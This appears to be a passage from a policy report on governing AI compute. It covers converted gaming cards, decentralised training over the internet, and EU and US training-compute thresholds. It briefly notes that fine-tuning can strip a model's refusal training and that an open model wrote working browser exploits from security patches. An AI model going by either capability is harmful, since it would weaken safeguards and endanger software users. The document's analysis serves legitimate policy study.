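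A video leaked in October reportedly shows workshops in China removing the processor and memory from RTX 5090s and soldering them onto new boards. Gaming cards are usually too thick to pack closely together and blow hot air around inside the case. The new boards have a cooler that pushes air out at one end, so a server can hold several. Fox and Lion says Tom's Hardware estimated that workshops were converting thousands of cards a day. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) also describes mass conversion but seems to rely on the same video.

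At 2,000 cards a day, the workshops would need about nine days to supply the 18,400 RTX 5090s for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. But that rate is an estimate from leaked footage, and nobody has shown that the cards went to one buyer or that anyone used them for training. Memory was also scarce in 2026, so the price increase is not clear proof of Chinese demand. Reports that Nvidia had stopped making the card may also have encouraged people to buy, though the company denied them, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

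Some sellers exaggerate what their modified cards can do. In *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, Gerke questioned the price and specifications of a supposed RTX 5090 with three times the normal memory. If workshops could make such a card reliably, it would close much of the memory gap with data-centre chips, but its links to other chips would be no better.

The clearest case of gaming cards replacing data-centre chips is small in scale. *Puro-2B* describes a model trained on Nvidia's RTX 5090 for less than $5,090. It cites policy and cost as the reasons Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips were out of reach, and calls the RTX 5090 the most practical alternative with 4-bit arithmetic.

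### Whack-a-Chip and the case against hardware limits

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that controls on hardware are futile because Chinese companies can obtain restricted chips and train excellent models on permitted ones. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, which did not need a licence at the time.

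The researchers read Tencent's published code to work out which chips could have run it. The paper contains no training experiments. The code used a communication library made for Nvidia chips and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since 2020. It was also set up for eight chips per server and let chips in different servers access each other's memory directly over a fast network, which pointed to data-centre hardware. The code does not show whether the chips were H20s or H100s, so the paper relies on Tencent's own statement for the exact chip.

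The method that identified Tencent's hardware also ruled out gaming cards, so Hunyuan-Large does not show that gaming cards can train such a model. Gupta and colleagues credit Tencent's chip, the H20, with three-quarters of the H100's performance, but Nvidia rates it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, only 15% of the H100's speed and slightly less than the RTX 4090's. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with four times the RTX 4090's bandwidth, and Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists its links to other chips at 900 GB/s, the same as the H100's. Tencent could train a large model on chips whose arithmetic was no faster than a gaming card's because they had the memory and links that gaming cards lack.

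Software helped too. Hunyuan-Large is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights, here 52 billion, for each token. Tencent reported training it on seven trillion tokens, which implies about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Meta used about 17 times as much for its largest Llama 3.1 model. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tencent's model matched or beat leading open models, including Llama 3.1, on several tests. This is good evidence that a company can build a useful model despite a limit on chips. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because the comparison was with models whose weights anyone could download, not with the best private models. Better methods also help developers with unrestricted hardware, who can apply them to many more chips.

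*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the H20, arguing that the United States was too slow to close gaps in otherwise sound controls and that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips. It cites the chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, who said that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. He had an interest in saying so, but the shortage he described is hard to reconcile with the claim that controls have no effect.

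Gupta and colleagues argue more convincingly that Nvidia and its buyers adapt to each new limit. Nvidia designs a product just below it, as it did with the RTX 4090D, while buyers improve their software and sometimes remove Nvidia's own restrictions. In 2024 Tiny Corp, an American start-up, published modified drivers that let RTX 4090s exchange data directly, which Gupta and colleagues say could make improvised data centres in China more effective. Instead of lowering the thresholds further, the researchers suggest that the US government identify specific dangerous uses and train models for them on restricted hardware to find out what a rival could already do.

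## Training AI across scattered consumer machines

The 23,400 gaming cards in the earlier example would draw about ten megawatts in one building, enough for a government to notice. If each card were in a different home, it would add less to that home's power use than a hair dryer. If machines that far apart could train a model together, rules aimed at large data centres would not cover them. Volunteers have already pooled larger numbers of home computers, but for work that is much easier to divide among separate machines.

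### Folding@home

Folding@home, a project founded in 2000, simulates how proteins move and change shape. When its researchers turned to the coronavirus in 2020, the number of active devices rose from about 30,000 to more than a million in under three months. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, estimate that its speed peaked at 1.01 exaflops, five times that of the fastest traditional supercomputer. An exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. About 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores were running at the peak. The researchers could not measure the speed directly because volunteers switched their machines on and off, so they counted devices and assumed that each was slower than a card released before 2015.

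Each step in a protein simulation depends on the previous one, so many computers cannot easily share one long simulation. Folding@home instead runs many short ones from different starting shapes. A volunteer's computer downloads a shape, simulates it for tens of minutes to a few days, and uploads the result. It has no contact with the server in between and never needs data from another volunteer's computer. The researchers combine the results into a statistical map of the protein's shapes, choose the most promising shapes, and send out another batch. The simulated missile flights on a PlayStation cluster were just as easy to divide.

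Ordinary AI training is not. Each machine has a copy of the model and works out a gradient from different text. The machines must then average their gradients, because the next step starts from the adjusted weights. In a data centre they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Take a model with ten billion parameters, a gradient of two bytes for each, and a connection of 100 megabits a second:

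10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 GB = 160,000 megabits

160,000 ÷ 100 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Uploads alone would take five years for a run of 100,000 steps, and longer from many homes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second and calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way.

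### Training alone for 500 steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange data far less often, which they called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. It trains alone for many steps, up to about 500.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarises all the changes it made.
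4. The sites exchange these differences, often in compressed form, and average them.
5. Each site applies the average to the shared model, adds some of the movement from earlier rounds to keep the direction steady, and begins again.

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that with eight sites, this method performed as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. Later versions also shrink each exchange. A site can round every change to four bits, or send only the largest changes. Participants in Covenant-72B, a 2026 training run, sent 64 of every 4,096 changes, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. They added the unsent changes to the next round's, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

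For the ten-billion-parameter model, if a training step takes ten seconds, the savings are:

| Exchange | Data to upload | Time at 100 megabits a second | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 99% |
| Every 500 steps, 16 bits | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 24% |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 5 GB | 7 minutes | 7% |
| Every 500 steps, largest changes only | 0.27 GB | 22 seconds | 0.4% |

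The table leaves out downloads. In Covenant-72B, each participant fetched everyone else's summary. Doing the same for this smaller model, at the same speed, would take each participant about seven minutes per round with 20 participants and six hours with 1,000. A central server could add up the summaries first, but the network would then depend on that server.

Two further versions reduce the waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) exchanges one part of the weights at a time, in the background, while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google researchers, eliminates waiting for slow or broken sites. The researchers were interested in huge company fleets, and when they simulated failures among 2.4 million chips, dividing the fleet into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40%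 to 86%. The largest developers therefore have their own reasons to improve these methods, and volunteers can use the published results.

Training alone for so long makes the sites' compute less effective. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, according to Epoch AI, which draws on the scaling experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). If the loss kept growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as one data centre to produce an equally good model. This estimate extends the trend far beyond the eight sites measured, so the real penalty could be much larger or smaller.

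### Fitting the model into one machine

DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, ten billion parameters need 160 GB, the full memory of five RTX 5090s. So a site in such a run is normally a server with eight data-centre chips, and hardly ever a home PC.

The start-up Pluralis splits the model instead. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the machine holding the next few. A passage of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 two-byte numbers per token, produces 42 megabytes of results, which take 1.7 seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold. In its 2026 run, outside contributors' machines typically spent 0.14 seconds on communication for every 0.28 seconds of calculation. Larger models suit this method better, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data to send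 but quadruples the arithmetic.

### The largest runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model yet trained from scratch over the internet and compares it with two earlier ones. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pluralis's run. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb.

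| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at once | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved providers only | Probably data-centre servers |
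| Covenant-72B (Templar network, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | At least 70, about 17 at once | At least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 outside machines, about 60 at once | Gaming, workstation and server cards |

The three larger runs relied on data-centre chips. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes servers on three continents that trained separately for about 38 minutes, then spent one to seven minutes exchanging 8-bit summaries. Consilience is less clear-cut. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* says the model was sized to train on a single high-end Nvidia server, and it needs about 640 GB of memory, compared with the 24 GB on an RTX 4090. However, the company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* lists the RTX 4090 among the hardware its network would accept.

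Covenant-72B is the best evidence that the method can produce a useful model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%, while guessing would score about 25%. Lidin and colleagues report that participants worked for 20 minutes and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. But uploading a compressed summary of about 2 GB at that speed would take more than two minutes, so the actual connections may have been faster.

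Nous Research had planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens but stopped after about 6% of them. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as a successful test and lists the network's next steps as smaller experiments and fine-tuning a ByteDance model.

Consumer cards have a longer record in small projects. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 volunteer run that took 22 days on consumer hardware, when a server with eight data-centre chips would have needed over three months. The much more ambitious Pluralis-8B run excluded H100s and similar chips and lasted 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster with the same peak speed would have. Its final training error was close to that of a reference run in one cluster, but both runs used the same compression, so the comparison cannot show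 how much the compression itself raised the error.

Only 55% of the outside machines had consumer cards (RTX 4090s and 5090s), as did about 40% of those connected by the end, although Avraham and colleagues call the outside machines predominantly consumer hardware. The rest had workstation or server cards. Half of the outside machines had more than 500 GB of main memory, far more than a gaming PC has, so many were probably servers, perhaps rented ones. Pluralis also ran about 44 machines of its own in a data centre. Only these handled the first and last parts of the model, and they supplied at least 30% of the total peak speed. No run near this size has yet depended only on people's home computers.

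### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Scattered machines may be more useful after the initial training than during it. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at problems. Each machine can do this independently, as in Folding@home, and can use a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date.

Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 for *INTELLECT-2*, a model with 32 billion parameters. In its launch announcement, the company invited anyone to contribute whatever hardware they had. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. The model still has to fit on the contributor's machine. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 64 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

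Prime Intellect returned to a centralised cluster to train its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3. The company evidently found a cluster worth paying for even though it had already built the software for scattered training.

### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

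The 2026 runs have not kept up that pace. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used about half as much as INTELLECT-1. Four runs are too few to establish a new trend, but a twentyfold increase each year would soon require an enormous amount of hardware.

Epoch AI used two existing networks to estimate how much hardware organisers could attract. It puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43 exaflops, higher than the Folding@home researchers' own cautious figure. At that speed, the volunteers' machines could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, own about $30 billion of equipment. Their specialised chips cannot train AI, but the same money would buy a data centre that could complete a training run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that networks that train AI over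 the internet could grow by 30 to 3,000 times, but would probably not catch up with the largest training runs this decade.

Newer gaming cards raise the first of those ceilings. If the 280,000 graphics processors in Folding@home had been RTX 5090s, running at the roughly 20% utilisation of Pluralis's middle stages, then in 100 days they would have performed

280,000 × 210 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.2 × 8,640,000 = 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

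That is the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, but the calculation assumes that a method tested on about 100 machines at a time works equally well on 2,700 times as many. The organisers would also have to buy the cards, for $2.4 billion at October's prices, or find enough people who already own one.

### What the rules would miss

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that centralised training is attractive to regulators because it is detectable. Training on home machines would remove that advantage, since nobody could find them from satellite images or electricity bills. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no fundamental technical barrier to decentralised training. The company has an obvious interest in that view, but training runs since then support it at small scale.

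Recruiting strangers, however, is very public. Pluralis's website showed how many machines were taking part and where they were. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join, but they came from only 612 internet addresses, and almost all were repeated attempts. Folding@home attracted a million devices for medical research during a pandemic, and a commercial AI model may never have the same appeal. A developer who wanted secrecy could not advertise like this and would have to buy the machines.

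Regulators also assume that somebody is in charge of a training run and can be ordered to stop it. Nous Research and Pluralis both had a good deal of control over their runs, although Nous describes its runs as coordinated by programs on a blockchain "with no human intermediary", and Pluralis says that no single participant ever holds the complete model. Nous chose the model, approved the contributors and ended the run. Pluralis operated the server that admitted every machine, and could expel one by refusing to renew its credentials. It also had its own machines at every stage of the model and saved copies every 500 steps, so it could presumably have put the whole model together. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their summaries through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company that a court could order to cut them off.

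Open participation makes it harder to hold a developer responsible for the finished model, because any contributor might tamper with it. Checking contributors' work is difficult because two identical chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Nous Research calls practical verification an open problem and warns that a lenient check would let attackers subtly influence the training. Templar tests a sample of the contributions to see whether they improve the model. Relying on strangers is a serious drawback for a developer building something valuable or dangerous. A company that can afford a frontier model can avoid this by building a data centre, which is also more efficient.

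Small sites with data-centre chips are a more immediate problem for regulators than home PCs. A Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s had a TPP of about 290,000. Twenty such participants would total 5.8 million, less than half the 12 million limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the same time would need about 21 times as much hardware. Together, its sites would far exceed the limit, but officials would see this only if they recognised that the sites were working as a unit, because each one alone would be far below it.

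## Training-compute thresholds and capable models on home computers

A threshold on total training compute applies to a model wherever its developer trained it, even at 20 small sites that each fall below the limits on clusters. The European Union, California and New York have put such thresholds into law. A developer that crosses one must take steps such as testing for serious dangers, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents to officials, but none of the three laws forbids training a model above the threshold.

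People at home can download a model whose weights somebody else has published and run it on a gaming card without crossing a training-compute threshold themselves. The thresholds can therefore achieve less if these models soon match the ones the laws single out.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute above | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup> | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
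| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The Commission can also designate models on other grounds | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order made developers tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. It also had a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

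EU law classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that lawmakers did not change this number when they amended the AI Act in 2026. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

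These duties began in August 2025, but enforcement started only a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

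A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include benchmark results, the number of registered users and whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have access to the model.

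In California, every developer that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The revenue test spares start-ups the most expensive paperwork, but a start-up with rich investors and little revenue could train one of the world's largest models and have only the lighter duties in California.

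### What a training threshold is for

The thresholds pick out a few very expensive models for closer scrutiny. Training compute is a practical measure for this because a developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows before training starts whether it will exceed the threshold, whereas a model's capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. Developers also already track compute, although counting it takes some care, and the European Commission (2025) added an annex on how to count it to its guidelines.

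Nobody crosses these thresholds by accident. Renting the 3,900 H200s needed for a 100-day run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about $28 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour. A single RTX 5090 would take 5,000 years to do the same computation.

The thresholds were not designed to stop copies from spreading. If a developer publishes a model's weights, its duties do not pass to everyone who downloads them, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Modifying a model rarely creates these duties either. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company cannot find out how much compute was used to train a systemic-risk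 model, the cutoff is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An RTX 5090 would take about 1,700 years to reach that cutoff, but a few hours of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

So a government's one good opportunity to influence an openly published model through law is before its release. After that, it can do little except prepare for what people might do with the model.

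### Frontier performance on one gaming card

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long it takes a model that fits on one top gaming card to match the best model in the world. They fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small open models and another to those of the leading models, then measured the average distance between them.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
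|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December.

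The size limit depends on the card's memory. Somala and Emberson assumed that a compressed model takes 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters need 21.6 GB. A conversation of about 8,000 tokens takes another 7 GB and the supporting software about 2 GB. Together, these nearly fill the 32 GB of an RTX 5090. The limit for the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, was about 28 billion parameters.

These assumptions are generous for models that reason at length. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers needs about 16 GB of memory to keep track of them. On an RTX 5090, that would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters, though programmers can reduce the memory required.

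Somala and Emberson also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. In their data, for example, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond, while OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024 scored 49%. But GPT-4o's rating on LM Arena was 85 points higher, so users would be expected to prefer its answer about 62% of the time. The lag on LM Arena was also much longer than on the written tests. Style can sway users, so their votes are an imperfect measure of ability, but the claim that home models are six months behind is probably at the optimistic end of the range.

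Judging by the list of its work in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI had not repeated the study by November 2026. Its closest update covers open models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. But many of these open models are far too big for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, has about a trillion parameters, so even compressed it would need at least 16 RTX 5090s.

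The scores in that update allow a rough check on the home models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, small enough for an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index 11 months earlier, in March 2025, with a score of 144.6. This is only one comparison, with an uncertainty of several points either way, and compressing the model to fit on the card would slightly reduce its quality. Still, it gives no sign that the "less than a year" finding no longer held in early 2026.

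Joining in has become more expensive, because by October 2026 the RTX 5090 cost more than three times as much as it did at the time of the study.

### Why small models catch up

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best explained about 200 models' results on some 40 benchmarks. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then separated the improvement due to more training compute from the improvement due to better software.

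That figure is uncertain, partly because a single score cannot capture everything a model does. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a lower estimate, that new training techniques and better data cut the training compute needed by a factor of three each year.

Developers also train small models for much longer than they used to. Any fixed training budget has a best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text. A developer who expects many people to run the model may choose a smaller one and train it on far more text than that balance calls for, because the extra training is a one-time cost and the smaller size saves money on every use. According to Epoch AI, recent open models used about 20 times as much text per parameter as a well-known 2022 study recommended.

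Even so, a model that fits on one card seldom crosses the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 40 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which puts the 32-billion-parameter version at roughly 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

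Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, takes even less compute. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems, with worked solutions written by a Google model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about one 400,000th of the EU threshold. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond, while Alibaba's own version of the Qwen model had scored 47%. The Qwen model must already have had most of the necessary knowledge, and the fine-tuning trained it to reason for longer.

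The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, extended to models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That clause would have applied to a large commercial distillation effort but not to s1-32B, whose training used about seven chip-hours.

The remaining gains came from storing weights in fewer bits, usually with a small loss of quality, and from cards with more memory. Companies running models in data centres benefit from many of the same improvements. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year because of competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

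### How a fixed threshold ages

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer can match what 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP bought at that time with

compute needed = 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 6<sup>years since December 2023</sup>

| Yearly saving | Needed in December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 | RTX 5090s needed for 100 days |
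|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 680 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 85 |

The last column is for December 2026 and assumes 30% utilisation. At the sixfold rate, 85 gaming cards costing about $720,000 could now do work that would have taken 18,400 cards three years earlier. The total is slightly below that of INTELLECT-1, the 2024 training run over the internet.

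INTELLECT-1 scored less than half as much as GPT-4 on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues' rate is an average for leading developers, who have the best data and methods and don't publish all of them. Savings at one capability level must also slow eventually, since no method can train a good model with almost no compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* has a far higher estimate in its title. At that rate, a single RTX 5090 could now do the job in nine days, but nobody is known to have come close.

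Still, a newer model can outscore an older one that took more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about twice the EU threshold, and gives the model's 2023 versions index scores of 122 and 126. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the threshold. The EU's presumption therefore covers GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5, which would be covered only if the Commission designated it.

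The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has also become low relative to the largest training runs. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The threshold was about half the compute used for GPT-4 when that was the largest model, and is now a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

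Whether the EU should raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on which models it wants to regulate. It would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, half of Grok 4's training compute, to single out the few largest models again. If it wants to keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4, it would have to lower the threshold, and would soon be regulating hundreds of small developers. Officials had a simpler decision with the PC limits of the 1990s, because faster ordinary products only gave them a reason to raise the limits.

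The Act favours the first aim. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces a passage defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the legal standard rises as the best models improve, even though the compute threshold stays fixed. But a model does not become harmless because a better one exists. If GPT-4 had been able to help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable model would be just as dangerous in 2026, and many more people could run it.

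Most of the political debate has been about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, the Commission had not committed to a change.

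From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But only the legislature can change them, much as Congress had to approve any change to its six-month review of computer exports.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Critics of compute thresholds also argue that training FLOP no longer predicts capability very well, partly because of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models' scores on its index rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing does not prove that these developments caused the faster gains, but if a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds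 more capability than a FLOP of ordinary training, two models with the same total training FLOP can differ greatly in capability.

The law still covers reinforcement learning. California's definition expressly adds it to the total, and the EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. But Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 show how weak the link between training compute and capability has become. Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, scored slightly more with about one 86th as much compute. The average trend, a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score, would explain a factor of only 2.7. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may owe part of its score to distillation or tuning for benchmarks. But even if the Grok 4 figure were ten times too high, the gap would still be larger than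 the trend predicts.

Computing at the time of use is a harder problem because none of the thresholds counts it. An RTX 5090 running a model with 32 billion parameters can generate about 100 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes about five seconds. If the model first reasons for 20,000 tokens, the answer takes more than three minutes and about 40 times as much computing, and may be much better. The computing used to train the model is the same in both cases. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* wrote that training compute used to be a good proxy for costs, but that reasoning models have changed this.

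A home user can wait three minutes for an answer. A company with a large data centre can run 10,000 copies of a model at once, which a home user cannot do. The number of chips somebody controls therefore matters more when models reason for longer, although total training compute becomes less informative. Longer reasoning may also be limited as a substitute for more training. According to Epoch AI, leading laboratories said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at that pace for only one or two years before running short of compute.

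Defenders of the thresholds can concede much of this, because a first filter only has to be easy to apply and roughly accurate. In the EU, developers can contest the result and officials can add models that the threshold missed. This defence depends on officials using their power to add models, but the Commission ranked the systemic-risk criteria among the lower priorities on its list for 2026. Those criteria matter most for capable models that took little compute to train.

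The thresholds may also give defenders time. Epoch AI concluded from the consumer-card study that any new frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, which complicates regulation. But if a developer has to test its largest models and finds a dangerous ability, companies can repair vulnerable software and governments can prepare for attacks before that ability reaches home computers.

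The lag between the best closed models and open ones gives some warning, but how useful that warning is depends on the danger. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. A browser maker can use half a year to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. A hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years cannot do much in that time, and neither can a government that needs to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

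## Ways to govern AI compute without policing every household device

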